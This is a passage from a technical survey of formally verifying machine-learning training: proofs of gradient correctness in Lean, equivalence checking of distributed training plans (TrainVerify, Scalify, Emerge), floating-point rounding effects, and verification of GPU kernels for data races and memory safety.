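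They used the method on a statistical model for testing whether hiring is fair. The majority group has a selection rate θ, and the minority group has a rate φ of at least 0.8θ. They proved that a minority applicant's overall chance of selection is at least 0.8 times that of a majority applicant. To do this, they compared the minority applicant with an imaginary applicant who has a rate of exactly 0.8θ and the same random number. Whenever the imaginary applicant is selected, the minority applicant is too, so the minority applicant's chance is at least as high.

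These theorems are about the translated function, so the translator and the random number generator both remain in the trusted computing base. Tristan and colleagues proved nothing about gradients, but they suggest that the method could help with stochastic gradient descent by treating the gradient computation in each step as an ordinary function and using probability theory only for the loop around it.

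### From the proof to the GPU

A proof about gradients is little help if the program that generates the GPU code has a bug, such as transposing the wrong matrix. Brett Koonce's lean4-mlir project addresses this problem. A user declares a network in Lean, and the project generates one graph for the whole training step, including the loss, the backward pass and the parameter update.

*On Verification*, the appendix to Koonce's book *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4*, describes how he ties the generated code to the proofs. Each backward graph is a data structure inside Lean. One function gives the graph's mathematical meaning, and another prints the graph as StableHLO, a text format that GPU compilers accept. A "bridge theorem" establishes that the mathematical meaning is the true derivative. For a ReLU, the graph passes the gradient through wherever the input is positive and returns 0 elsewhere,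 and the theorem requires that no input be exactly 0. Another lemma shows that plugging one graph into another composes their meanings, which extends the result from single layers to whole networks.

The printer itself has not been proved correct. According to *Lean 4 → MLIR → GPU*, the project's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the compiler, its runtime and the step from real numbers to 32-bit ones must also be trusted. The proofs cover five image classifiers, from ResNet-34, a convolutional network, to ViT-Tiny, a transformer. ResNet-34 reached 74.14% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark. In all seven main ImageNet comparisons, the results were within 0.2 percentage points of an ordinary implementation in JAX, Google's library. This is good evidence that the trusted parts work, at least for these networks.

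The April 2026 version had no unfinished proofs, but Reservoir listed 30 axioms alongside its 45 theorems, so much of the mathematics was still assumed. Koonce has since removed all the axioms. Some theorems in the appendix are true by definition. For example, the general theorem for ReLU defines the backward pass as whatever Lean's mathematical library returns for the derivative, and the library returns 0 where no derivative exists. Only the separate ReLU theorem for nonzero inputs is informative.

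Koonce also proved bounds on rounding error for a small MNIST network. The bounds allow its outputs to drift by up to 5,100, whereas the largest drift he measured was 0.000016. They are valid but far too loose to give confidence in the accuracy of a particular run.

### TorchLean's shared graph and its CUDA boundary

George and colleagues want execution, differentiation and checking in TorchLean to use the same graph with the same meaning. TorchLean defines each operation once and can interpret that definition over exact real numbers for proofs, a model of 32-bit arithmetic for execution, or intervals to bound the outputs. The shape of an array is part of its type, so code that pairs a parameter with a gradient of the wrong shape doesn't compile.

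A TorchLean program can run its operations immediately, as PyTorch normally does, or build a computation graph of them first. George and colleagues prove that every immediate run corresponds to a graph with the same values and gradients. They also prove that building the graph preserves the program's results, but so far only for a restricted class of forward programs.

Running everything through Lean's own definitions is very slow. In one test on a small neural controller, an optimisation stage took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds with TorchLean's exact model of 32-bit arithmetic. TorchLean can therefore call GPU code written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Lean has access to each GPU operation's name and types but not its code. George and colleagues therefore attach an explicit assumption to each call that, for stated shapes, number formats, memory layouts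 and orders of addition, the GPU's result agrees with Lean's definition, exactly or within a tolerance. They test these assumptions but don't prove them.

George and colleagues prove that their definition of FlashAttention, a fast way to compute attention one tile at a time, equals ordinary attention. But the definition ignores the tile sizes, so the theorem can't reveal a bug in how a GPU kernel handles its tiles.

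In a newer version, George and colleagues use LibTorch, PyTorch's C++ library, for the GPU work. LibTorch computes the values and each operation's local gradient, while Lean code records the operations and runs the backward pass. A failure to add the contributions 4 and 3 would be a fault in the Lean code, which a proof could cover, but a wrong value for the 4 could come from LibTorch. LeanDojo's *Proof Systems Beyond Bounds*, part of TorchLean's documentation, notes that an ordinary PyTorch user must trust both the differentiation engine and the GPU kernels.

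### What a correct gradient leaves open

Training can fail to converge even when every gradient is correct. In the example, the loss at x = 3 is 12 and the gradient is 7. A step from there with a learning rate of 0.1 moves x to 2.3 and lowers the loss to 7.59. With a learning rate of 1.2, a step from x = 3 moves x to −5.4 and raises the loss to 23.76.

If the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, any learning rate below 2/L is guaranteed to lower the loss, unless the gradient is already zero. Here L is 2, so the learning rate has to be below 1. Koonce proved a version of this result in Lean that tolerates a small error in the gradient, and worked out an explicit value of L for a linear classifier. The result covers one step of plain gradient descent and doesn't show that a run reaches a minimum. Finding a useful L for a deep network is much harder. TorchLean includes Adam and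 other popular optimisers as runnable code, but its gradient theorem doesn't cover the parameter update.

A verified backward pass may also compute the gradient of the wrong loss. With the faulty mask for GLM-5.3-Flash, it would have correctly computed the gradient of the faulty loss.

Even with the right loss, the model may do badly on new data. In one of Koonce's demonstrations, a network that classifies plant leaves scored 99.57% on photographs taken in a laboratory and 17.80% on those taken in the field.

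Some proofs address performance on new data, but for much simpler learners or under strong assumptions. Tristan and colleagues verified a textbook result about decision stumps, which give a number the label 1 if it is at or below a threshold and 0 otherwise. The learner sets its threshold to the largest training example with label 1, so it can mislabel only numbers between its threshold and the true one. In outline, if new examples fall in that gap with probability more than ε, all n training examples must have missed a region of probability at least ε, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With 59 examples, the error rate is at most 5% with at least 95% confidence. While formalizing the proof, they found errors and missing details in several published versions.

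This guarantee assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training data, which was not true of the leaves. Tristan and colleagues also describe a proof by Alexander Bagnall and Gordon Stewart that bounds the error of neural networks whose weights take only a limited set of values. One form of their bound uses a separate test set, so it doesn't depend on how the network was trained and would hold even if every gradient had been wrong.

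## Checking graph rewrites and distributed training plans

The gradient theorems in TorchLean and Certigrad are about the computation graph that a researcher wrote, but a large training run executes a version that a compiler has rewritten to run faster. The compiler may replace 2x + 3x with 5x, delete two transposes that cancel out, or fuse a matrix product and the addition after it into a single GPU kernel.

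Other software then splits the graph, because the model is too big for one processor. The parameters of Meta's Llama 3 405B take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, about ten times the memory of an 80-gigabyte GPU. Engineers usually combine several ways of splitting. Data parallelism gives different training examples to different groups of processors, tensor parallelism cuts individual arrays into pieces, and pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different processors. The result is an execution plan, which lists what each processor computes and what it sends to the others.

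### Equivalence as the specification

If f is the function the original model computes and g is the function the plan computes, the plan is correct when

g(x) = f(x) for every input x.

Nobody has to write this specification, because the original model already defines what the plan should compute. However, the plan inherits any mistake in the original. The faulty loss mask for GLM-5.3-Flash would appear in both graphs, so comparing them would not reveal it.

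Suppose a model multiplies x = (1, 2) by w = (3, 4) entry by entry and adds the products, which gives 1·3 + 2·4 = 11. A plan might split both lists across two devices, so that device 0 computes 1·3 = 3 and device 1 computes 2·4 = 8. A communication step called an all-reduce then adds the two results and gives both devices the total, 11. If the plan lacks this step, device 0 continues with 3 and device 1 with 8. The program doesn't crash, because each device still has a single number, as the next step requires.

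An all-reduce can also include too many devices. Suppose devices 2 and 3 process a different example, (5, 6), with the same w. They compute 15 and 24, and should both end up with 39. If the software runs one all-reduce over all four devices instead of one for each pair, every device gets 50.

Mistakes like these are common. For *TrainVerify*, Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) searched the commit logs and issue reports of three training frameworks for bugs specific to splitting. They found 26 in Megatron-LM, 28 in DeepSpeed and 25 in nnScaler, a framework that searches for good plans automatically. Of these 79 bugs, 53 involved incorrectly split operations, 26 involved communication and 9 involved scheduling, with some bugs counted twice.

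One of the Megatron-LM bugs affected runs that split each sequence over several devices. The code multiplied the loss by the number of those devices to cancel a later division. One setting replaced that division with a division by the number of tokens but kept the multiplication, so with four devices per sequence, the gradients were four times too large. According to Lu and colleagues, users, developers and volunteers took ten days to reproduce the problem and find the cause, and people had filed more than five other issues about the same code in the year before the fix.

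Tests catch some of these bugs, but a tester can't run Llama 3 405B on one device to get a correct result for comparison. A smaller test may miss a bug that appears only at full scale. A correct plan also gives slightly different results from the original because it adds numbers in a different order, so a tester may mistake a small error caused by a bug for rounding.

### How TrainVerify checks a plan

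TrainVerify applies translation validation to execution plans, checking each plan before the run starts. The planner itself therefore doesn't need to be proved correct, and it can search thousands of unusual ways to split a model.

TrainVerify takes two graphs, one for the model on a single device and one for the distributed training plan. Each must cover a complete training step, including the backward pass, the parameter update and measurements such as the size of the gradient. PyTorch normally records only the forward pass, so TrainVerify reconstructs the backward pass from PyTorch's differentiation rules.

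It then replaces every number with a symbol that can stand for any real number. In the example, the original graph computes x₁w₁ + x₂w₂, device 0 computes x₁w₁ and device 1 computes x₂w₂. Arithmetic on real numbers involves no rounding, so the order of additions doesn't affect the result.

To compare the graphs, the tool needs a record of which pieces belong to which tensor. The planner produces this record, which Lu and colleagues call lineage. It includes how to recover each original tensor from its pieces, by joining them end to end, adding them up, or taking any one of them if they are all copies. In the example, the two pieces of x join end to end, and after the all-reduce each device should have a full copy of the result.

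Finally, TrainVerify asks the SMT solver Z3 for a counterexample. If the plan lacks the all-reduce, the question for device 0 is whether there are real numbers with

x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ ≠ x₁w₁.

Without the all-reduce, the two sides differ for some values, such as x₂ = w₂ = 1, so TrainVerify rejects the plan and reports those values. Adding the all-reduce makes the two sides the same expression, so no counterexample exists. TrainVerify first simplifies the expressions, which is enough to show the match in simple cases like this one, and calls the solver only when simplification fails.

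The lineage comes from unproved code, so it might be wrong. Suppose the plan lacks the all-reduce and the lineage describes 3 and 8 as partial sums. That description is true, so the check passes at this point. But if the next operation squares its input, the original program squares 11 and gets 121, while the devices get 9 and 64, which are neither copies of 121 nor parts that add up to it. In the middle of a model, the lineage is a certificate, and a false entry makes some later check fail. At the inputs and final outputs, it is part of the specification. If it described the final gradients as partial sums and the training code used them as if they were complete, the proved statement would not match how the gradients were used.

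A formula for a whole language model would be far too long for a solver, so TrainVerify cuts both graphs into stages at the tensors that have lineage. For each stage, it assumes that the inputs match and proves that the outputs do too. It checks many stages at once to save time, so it often assumes a match that it hasn't proved yet. This isn't circular, because no value in the graph depends on itself and the tool accepts the plan only if every stage passes.

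### Shrinking the arrays

Even a single stage can contain millions of variables. In Llama 3 405B, for example, each token's internal vector has 16,384 entries. But most of this is repetition. In a matrix product C = AB, every entry of C comes from the same formula,

cᵢⱼ = aᵢ₁b₁ⱼ + aᵢ₂b₂ⱼ + … ,

applied to a different row of A and column of B. TrainVerify therefore checks the same graph with much smaller arrays, a method that Lu and colleagues call shape reduction.

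The smaller arrays must still have compatible shapes. To multiply A by B, the number of columns of A must equal the number of rows of B. If an operation reshapes N entries into a P by Q grid, then P × Q must equal N. A dimension split over eight devices needs at least eight entries. The tool collects all such conditions and uses a solver to find the smallest arrays that meet them.

The dimension that a matrix product sums over can't shrink to 1. If it did, a plan that took a maximum where the model takes a sum would pass the check, because the sum and the maximum of a single number are both that number. With two numbers the results can differ. For example, the sum of 1 and 2 is 3, but their maximum is 2.

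Checking lists of two entries is enough for any operation that, like addition, can combine its inputs in any order and grouping. If the model's operation f and the plan's operation g agree on every pair of numbers, they agree on every three, because f(a, b, c) = f(f(a, b), c) and the same holds for g. By induction, they agree on lists of any length.

For the other dimensions, Lu and colleagues rely on a property of most operations. When the output position moves by one, the input positions it depends on move by a fixed amount. If two such patterns agree at positions 0 and 1 along every dimension, they agree everywhere, much as two straight lines that share two points are the same line.

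This proof is on paper, and no proof assistant has checked it. In the preprint, Lu and colleagues claimed that agreement at a single output position was enough to show that two functions with regular patterns are the same. But copying a list of three numbers and reversing it both follow regular patterns and agree in the middle position, even though they are different functions. A proof assistant would have rejected the preprint's argument. The published version requires agreement at positions 0 and 1 along every dimension.

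The published argument also has weaknesses. It covers two functions on arrays of one size, but the tool infers results for large arrays from checks on small ones, which works only if each operation follows the same pattern at both sizes. For example, "take the second entry" and "take the last entry" give the same result on a list of two but not on a list of three. Averages also need care because they depend on the grouping. The average of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, but averaging 1 and 2 first, and then averaging the result with 3, gives 2.25. An average can be treated as a sum followed by a division, but the right divisor depends on the size. A plan that always divided by 4 would pass if the tool happened to shrink that dimension to four entries. The hand-written shrinking rule for each operation has to rule out such coincidences.

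### Masks, embeddings and top-k

Some common operations in language models don't apply the same formula at every position, so the proof doesn't cover them directly. Lu and colleagues treat each one as a special case.

A causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The mask would have no effect on a sequence of one token, so the tool keeps at least two, which lets the mask block the first token from attending to the second.

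An embedding layer looks up each token's vector in a table. A solver has trouble with a lookup when the row number is a symbol, so TrainVerify gives every token in the input its own fixed row and uses symbols only for the contents of the rows. Lu and colleagues argue that this loses nothing, because each row can still hold any vector. This seems right for the lookup itself, but it is less clear for the backward pass. When a token occurs twice in a text, its row receives two contributions to the gradient, and the software has to add them. This never happens if all the tokens are different, so TrainVerify might pass a plan that overwrote the first contribution with the second.

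Mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 use top-k selection to send each token to the few sub-networks, or experts, that score highest for it. Lu and colleagues found it infeasible to run this selection on symbols, so the solver proves nothing about the selection itself. Instead, the tool applies a fixed rule to check that the same symbols go into the selection in both graphs, and then passes on a table that shows which experts were chosen.

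Developers sometimes make a plan deliberately inexact. For instance, training software for DeepSeek-V3 often restricts each token to experts on certain machines to reduce communication. TrainVerify would reject such a plan, so a user can tell it to substitute the exact computation for that step. The proof then covers a plan that differs from the one that runs, and someone has to judge whether the difference is harmless.

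### What TrainVerify found

Lu and colleagues checked plans for six models. The published version of the tool is much faster than the preprint version, partly because it chooses the smallest arrays for each stage separately instead of for the whole graph at once. It also ran on a different machine.

| Model | GPUs in the plan | Time, preprint | Time, published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 512 | 0.5 hours | 0.2 hours |
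| Llama 3 70B | 512 | 7.5 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Llama 3 405B | 8,192 | 47 hours | 8.0 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 16B | 128 | 0.5 hours | 0.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 236B | 512 | 3.5 hours | 2.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 2,048 | 31 hours | 9.0 hours |

Nine hours of checking on one server is short compared with weeks of training on thousands of GPUs. The checking time hardly depends on the size of the arrays, as expected from shape reduction, but it grows with the number of layers and pieces. The DeepSeek-V3 671B plan approximates the official one because nnScaler couldn't express the same combination of splits.

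To test the tool, Lu and colleagues recreated 14 of the 79 real bugs in plans for Llama 3 8B. The tool rejected each plan within a minute. Four failed before the solver had to compare any outputs, either because an operation needed a value that nothing had produced yet or because the arrays no longer fitted together. Lu and colleagues chose the 14 cases themselves, so the result doesn't give a detection rate for bugs in general. The tool doesn't cover bugs in how the software manages memory buffers.

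TrainVerify also exposed three new kinds of fault in nnScaler, which nnScaler's developers confirmed. One would have damaged training because some plans split each sequence into parts without splitting the table of positions to match, so every part was processed as if it were the start of a text. The other two did no harm in the cases observed. In one, several operations wrote to the same tensor, but all wrote equal values. In the other, the backward graph used tensors that nothing had produced, but the error didn't carry over into the generated code.

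The tool is about 6,000 lines of unverified Python, including symbolic versions of about 40 operations, which took the developers 32 hours to write by hand. The trusted computing base also contains Z3, the paper proof, the code that extracts the graphs, and the code that turns the approved plan into a program. Both graphs come from nnScaler, so they would still match if nnScaler made the same error translating the researcher's model both times.

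TrainVerify covers the update step less thoroughly than the rest, treating the optimiser as a single operation on each device. It supports only the first stage of ZeRO, which saves memory by spreading the optimiser's stored values over the devices, and not the later stages, which also spread out the gradients and parameters. The tool cannot check Megatron-LM directly, because Megatron-LM's splitting logic is ordinary code that does not record lineage. Lu and colleagues suggest that developers could extract a graph from such code and add the lineage by hand or with other tools.

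### Merging equal expressions

An SMT solver does a lot of unnecessary work when two graphs are nearly the same. People who compare graphs by hand usually rewrite one graph step by step until it matches the other. Equality saturation automates this.

Take the question of whether (x + y) − y equals x. Suppose the available rules are

- p + q = q + p
- (p + q) − r = p + (q − r)
- q − q = 0
- p + 0 = p.

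A program that replaces expressions as it goes might first turn x + y into y + x. The second rule then gives y + (x − y), which doesn't help. Equality saturation avoids this problem by keeping every expression in a data structure called an e-graph, which groups equal expressions into classes. The first rule puts y + x into the same class as x + y. The second rule can still apply to x + y, and it adds x + (y − y) to the class of the whole expression. The third puts y − y into the class of 0, and the fourth then merges the class of x + (y − y) with the class of x. The original expression and x are now in the same class, so they are equal.

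To compare a model with a plan, a tool puts both graphs into one e-graph, marks their inputs as equal, and applies rewrite rules until nothing changes. If every rule is correct and the two outputs end up in the same equivalence class, the graphs are equivalent.

*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou et al., 2025) uses this method in a tool called Scalify. Besides equalities, Scalify tracks how each tensor in the plan relates to its original. In the example with two devices, it starts from the fact that x and w are each split in two. Under one rule, if both inputs of a product are split along the dimension it sums over, each device holds a partial sum. Under another, an all-reduce turns partial sums into the full result. If the all-reduce is missing, the second rule doesn't apply, so the outputs don't match, and Scalify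 reports the first operation it couldn't match and its line in the source code.

Scalify also has to track how data is arranged, because arrays with the same shape can hold their entries in different orders. If a 2 by 3 array has rows (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), reshaping it to 3 by 2 gives the rows (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6), while transposing it gives (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6). Zulkifli and colleagues describe a bug of this kind in Transformers NeuronX, Amazon's software for running language models on its own chips. The code reshaped the attention layer's output directly when it should have reshaped it differently and then transposed it, but this raised no error because the result had the right shape.

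Scalify checked a plan for Llama 3.1 405B in 2 minutes and 37 seconds on a six-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. It saves time by treating a split tensor as one labelled object, however many entries it has, and by reusing results when several layers have the same structure. This time is not directly comparable with TrainVerify's eight hours, because Scalify checked graphs for running a trained model on 32 processor cores, with no backward pass or optimiser, whereas TrainVerify checked a full training step on 8,192 GPUs.

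This speed requires trusting more rules. Zulkifli and colleagues wrote 25 general rules by hand, in about 6,500 lines of code, and their argument that Scalify is sound assumes that these rules are sound. A small omission could make a rule unsound. If the rule about partial sums left out the condition that the split runs along the summed dimension, it would also apply when one matrix is split by rows and the other by columns. Each device would then hold a different block of the result, and Scalify would wrongly approve adding the blocks together.

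Scalify can raise a false alarm on two equivalent graphs if matching them requires a rule it lacks or depends on operations on both sides of a point where the tool cut the graph. It also handles only reshapes that merge or split dimensions. A Scalify report is therefore a reason to inspect a line of code, while a TrainVerify counterexample gives specific values for which the two graphs produce different results. Zulkifli and colleagues suggest that developers compare gradients to confirm a report.

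Scalify detected 17 of 19 bugs recreated from earlier studies and found five new ones in Amazon's frameworks. A model that passes the check can still perform badly because of a software bug, which may be in the original graph, the GPU kernels or the compiler stages that come after the graph. Zulkifli and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim that only rounding or faulty hardware can explain bad performance in a model that passes.

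### Comparing implementations from different frameworks

A distributed training plan and the original program come from the same source code, so their differences follow a few patterns that people can write rules for. But two teams that implement the same model independently may use different operations throughout. For example, developers often build a model in Hugging Face's Transformers library and then serve it with vLLM, which has its own faster implementation of the model. If the two implementations differ, scores measured with one may not apply to the other.

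Zhan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, present Emerge, a tool that finds its own rules. It runs both versions on the same input and looks for places where the intermediate values match. In the small language model GPT-2, for example, Transformers computes one layer with an operation called addmm, while vLLM uses one called linear and stores the matrix transposed. Emerge notices that the results agree, and proposes the rule

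linear(a, transpose(c), b) = addmm(b, a, c).

It then tries to validate the rule before adding it to its e-graph. An accepted rule applies wherever its pattern occurs, so a rule found in the first layer can be reused in later layers with the same pattern.

Matching values are weak evidence, so the validation matters. For operations with a simple definition, Emerge uses an SMT solver. Another of its rules for GPT-2 equates cutting an array into pieces of 512 with cutting it into three equal pieces, and the solver proves this under the condition that the dimension has 3 × 512 entries. For operations whose inner workings the graph doesn't show, such as vLLM's fused attention kernel, Emerge can only test the rule on random inputs. It also validated the rule for linear and addmm this way. A verdict of "equivalent" that depends on such a rule relies partly on testing and partly on proof.

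Emerge also has a loose standard for matches, by default accepting differences of about 0.01. It can merge two arrays of parameters or other inputs because their values match, without further validation. Two short, unrelated lists of parameters would match if every entry had an absolute value below 0.005. This is unlikely with a large matrix of ordinary weights, but Emerge searches for matches everywhere, so it tends to find the coincidental ones that its checks allow.

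Zhan and colleagues report that Emerge detected 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 new issues that developers later confirmed. If Emerge can't connect the two outputs within a set number of rounds, it stops and reports the first mismatch it can identify. As with Scalify, this may mean that the versions differ or only that the tool didn't find the right rule. Such a tool is useful for finding bugs even if its rules are imperfect, because developers can check each report, but relying on a clean result requires trusting every rule behind it.

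### Proving a rewrite rule for every size

Compilers rely on rewrite rules too, usually without checking the result. XLA, the compiler behind Google's JAX, runs a simplifier with hundreds of these rules every time it compiles a program, so a wrong rule could damage any model that contains the pattern it matches. In *TensorRight* (2025), Jai Arora, Sirui Lu and colleagues set out to prove such rules correct automatically, for arrays with any number of axes of any length.

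Checking a rewrite rule at a few small sizes isn't enough. For example, a rule might replace "reverse the list" with "move the first entry to the end". On (a, b), both operations give (b, a), but on (a, b, c), the first gives (c, b, a) and the second gives (b, c, a). The same problem arises with the number of axes. Swapping the first and last axes of an array is equivalent to reversing the order of all its axes when there are two or three, but not when there are four. A solver that checked only lists of up to two entries and arrays of up to three axes would approve both false rules.

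TrainVerify checks a single plan with known shapes, whereas a compiler rule has to hold for infinitely many shapes. An automatic proof of a rule therefore needs an argument that checking a finite set of cases is enough, like the argument about straight lines behind shape reduction. According to *TensorRight*, earlier verified systems either needed people to guide the proofs, couldn't prove rules for all sizes, or didn't support XLA's more complicated operations and the conditions attached to its rules.

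Proving a rule takes more effort than checking one plan, but the proof covers every later use until the rule changes. Proved rules would also suit equality saturation, because an e-graph can record which rule justified each merge. A small verified checker could then replay the record, so nobody would have to trust the search that produced it. Scalify's rules would need their own proofs because, unlike ordinary simplifier rules, they relate tensors on different devices.

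## GPU kernels and floating-point arithmetic

TrainVerify and TorchLean's gradient theorem both treat numbers as exact, whereas a GPU rounds most results. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits. It can store every whole number up to 2²⁴, which is 16,777,216, but the next one it can store is 16,777,218. When an exact result falls halfway between two storable numbers, the hardware normally picks the one whose last binary digit is 0. So 16777216 + 1 rounds back to 16777216, and in 32-bit arithmetic

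(16777216 + 1) − 16777216 = 0

(16777216 − 16777216) + 1 = 1.

With real numbers both lines give 1, so a solver that reasons about real numbers will prove the two programs equivalent.

### Why the order of additions changes

A GPU sums a long list by giving parts of it to different threads and then combining their partial sums. Because of rounding, three programs without bugs can add the list 16777216, 1, 1, 1 in different orders and return different totals. The exact total is 16777219, which 32-bit floating point can't store. A single thread working from left to right rounds away each 1 and returns 16777216. Two threads that each add a pair get 16777216 and 2, which sum to 16777218. A single thread working from right to left first gets 3, then rounds 16777219 to 16777220.

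GPU types differ in how many processing units and how much fast memory they have. Software therefore divides the same matrix product differently on each type, which changes the order of additions (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*). Delays in fetching data also affect which threads run first, so if a kernel lets threads add to a shared total as they finish, even two runs on the same GPU can differ.

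George and colleagues note that cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix arithmetic, may select different implementations of the same operation. Libraries usually choose an implementation based on the shape of the matrices, which includes the batch size. A serving engine that batches users' requests may therefore compute slightly different numbers for the same prompt in a larger batch. Splitting a model over several devices has a similar effect. In *AutoParallel*, Wang, Purandare and colleagues (2026) present a tool from Meta that searches for distributed training plans, and they claim only that its plans perform the same computation as a single device apart from the order of additions.

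These differences can grow over a long training run. Srivastava and colleagues trained models on three types of GPU with the same software version, random seed and deterministic settings, and the results still diverged. Models trained this way can have similar overall accuracy but give very different predictions.

### Proofs that rounding can defeat

Rounding matters most when a proof leaves little margin. Suppose a classifier accepts an input x when its score is above 0, and computes the score as (16777216 + x) − 16777216. With real numbers the score is x, so a verifier can prove that the classifier accepts every x between 0.5 and 1. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic the score is 0 for all of these inputs, so the classifier rejects them.

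Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that numerical error can be exploited to refute claims that a network is robust, as George and colleagues summarise the result. Szász and others (2025) argued that a verifier can be sound for the real-valued model but unsound for the deployed floating-point network. Both results concern proofs about trained networks, but they apply equally to pipeline proofs over real numbers, which also ignore floating-point rounding.

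### Bringing rounding into the proof

One remedy is to define the hardware's arithmetic bit by bit inside the proof assistant. Lean's proof kernel can't verify statements about the processor's own floating-point numbers, so TorchLean (George et al.) includes its own exact model of 32-bit arithmetic, IEEE32Exec. The model follows the standard that most processors use, and covers rounding, very small numbers, infinities and NaN ("not a number"), the result of an undefined calculation such as ∞ − ∞.

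TorchLean used this model, IEEE32Exec, in the controller test, which took about 1,212 seconds, compared with 0.015 seconds in PyTorch, a ratio of roughly 80,000. The test was a step in designing the controller that searched for inputs at which the controller violates its stability condition. Both runs started from the same weights and tried ten candidate inputs with one gradient step each. PyTorch used compiled code and the processor's arithmetic circuits, while IEEE32Exec computed each rounded result in software. Nine of the ten candidates had a positive loss in PyTorch, compared with seven in TorchLean, so the ratio doesn't measure only the slowdown from exact rounding.

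Even a bit-exact model of floating-point arithmetic is not enough to predict what a GPU will return, because the floating-point standard doesn't specify the order for adding the terms of a sum. A proof about a GPU's result must therefore be based on the order the GPU used.

Another remedy is to prove how large the rounding error can get. Barring overflow and underflow, each basic operation returns its exact result multiplied by 1 + δ, where δ is at most 2⁻²⁴ in size. For a sum of n numbers, these errors add up to at most

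(n − 1) · 2⁻²⁴ · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|),

and this holds for every order of addition. For the list 16777216, 1, 1, 1 the bound is just over 3. The left-to-right sum was wrong by exactly 3, so the bound is hardly wasteful there.

George and colleagues prove error bounds for individual operations and combine them through the whole graph. They also compute with intervals, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. For 16777216 + 1 this gives the interval from 16777216 to 16777218, and subtracting 16777216 leaves 0 to 2, which contains the true answer, 1. Ordinary rounding at both ends would give just 0 and so exclude the true answer.

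Worst-case bounds become looser as calculations get longer. For 4,096 numbers close to 1, the formula allows an error of about 1, but the actual error is usually far smaller because errors in different directions cancel. The looseness multiplies across layers, so Koonce's bound for a small network, though valid, allowed a drift of 5,100.

The remaining approach is to fix the order of additions in the kernel. The kernel then returns the same bits on all runs, and a proof about that order covers them all. This can slow the kernel, because threads may have to wait for each other and the library can't always choose the fastest way to divide a matrix. Srivastava and colleagues describe the loss of efficiency as significant, and add that a fixed order on one type of GPU doesn't give matching results on another.

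Computing with more digits and then rounding doesn't always remove the differences caused by adding numbers in a different order. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of adding 10.02, about 13.1628 and 0.2 in two different orders. The 32-bit totals differ only in their last binary digit, but they lie next to a rounding boundary. Rounded to 16 bits, one becomes 23.390625 and the other 23.375. Srivastava and colleagues therefore record which way the first machine rounded in such cases, so that a second machine can do the same. With this record, different types of GPU produced identical weights for GPT-2.

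Fixing the order of operations makes results repeatable without making them more accurate. In single precision, a kernel that always computes (16777216 + 1) − 16777216 returns 0 every time, although the exact answer is 1.

### Data races and memory errors

Many bugs in GPU kernels are unrelated to rounding. A kernel runs on thousands of threads, arranged in blocks, and the threads in a block exchange data through shared memory. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey et al., 2025) uses softmax as an example. To compute the softmax of four numbers with four threads, thread i writes e to the power xᵢ into slot i of a shared array and waits at a barrier until all four have written. It then adds up the four slots and divides its own value by the total.

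If the programmer leaves out the barrier, thread 0 might read slot 1 before thread 1 has written to it. This is a data race, which occurs when two threads use the same location, at least one writes to it, and nothing determines which goes first. The timing may happen to be right in every test on a particular GPU, but a proof that a kernel has no data races rules out such conflicts for every possible timing. Memory safety is a separate property, which requires a kernel to read and write only inside the arrays it has permission to use.

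*ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo et al., 2025) proves both properties with VerCors, a verifier for parallel programs. In VerCors, a thread needs a permission of 1 to write to a memory location and any fraction of that to read it. The permissions for one location never add up to more than 1, so while one thread can write there, no other thread can read or write there. A language model annotates the kernel to describe how threads share permissions, and VerCors checks the annotations with an SMT solver.

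ProofWright proved memory safety and freedom from data races for 74% of the kernels that a language model had written for the first level of KernelBench, a benchmark for writing GPU versions of PyTorch programs. This took about three minutes per kernel on average. ProofWright also proved that 14% of the kernels compute the intended function, and all of these process each number separately.

One of the faulty kernels computes the sigmoid function four numbers at a time. If the length of the input isn't a multiple of 4, several blocks try to handle the same leftover numbers. The kernel passed its unit tests, and Nvidia's race checker didn't find the fault.

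ProofWright overstates its guarantee in claiming that the system never verifies an incorrect program because a wrong annotation will fail to verify. The annotations include the kernel's preconditions. If the model adds the condition that the length is a multiple of 4, the sigmoid kernel could pass, but the proof would not cover other lengths.

### Faster kernels and a stricter specification

The fastest kernels use hardware features that ProofWright doesn't support, such as tensor cores, which are circuits for multiplying small matrices. *KernelArmor* (Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues, 2026) extends VerCors to handle many of these features. Of the 740 implementations tested, which contain 1,370 kernels, the extended tool proved 11.4% safe, reported a potential bug in 78.6% and couldn't decide the rest.

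Most of the reported bugs occur only with unusual inputs. Integer overflow accounts for just over half. One pooling kernel computes b·C + c with 32-bit integers before converting the result to 64 bits. If b is 65,536 and C is 32,768, the product is 2³¹, one more than the largest signed 32-bit integer, but few users will ever have a batch that large with so many channels. A developer could fix the kernel by converting earlier, or add a size limit to the specification and prove the same code safe. The 78.6% figure therefore depends heavily on which inputs the specification allows, and is not the share of kernels that fail in ordinary use. Of the 100 older kernels from ProofWright's evaluation, KernelArmor proved 89 safe.

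Some of the bugs could damage training even when no array is huge. One AI-written kernel for a backward pass reads gradients from a cache and then clears them. If two positions in a sequence share a cache entry, one block may clear the entry before another has read it, and the second position gets zeros instead of its gradient. The program doesn't crash, and every memory access stays within bounds.

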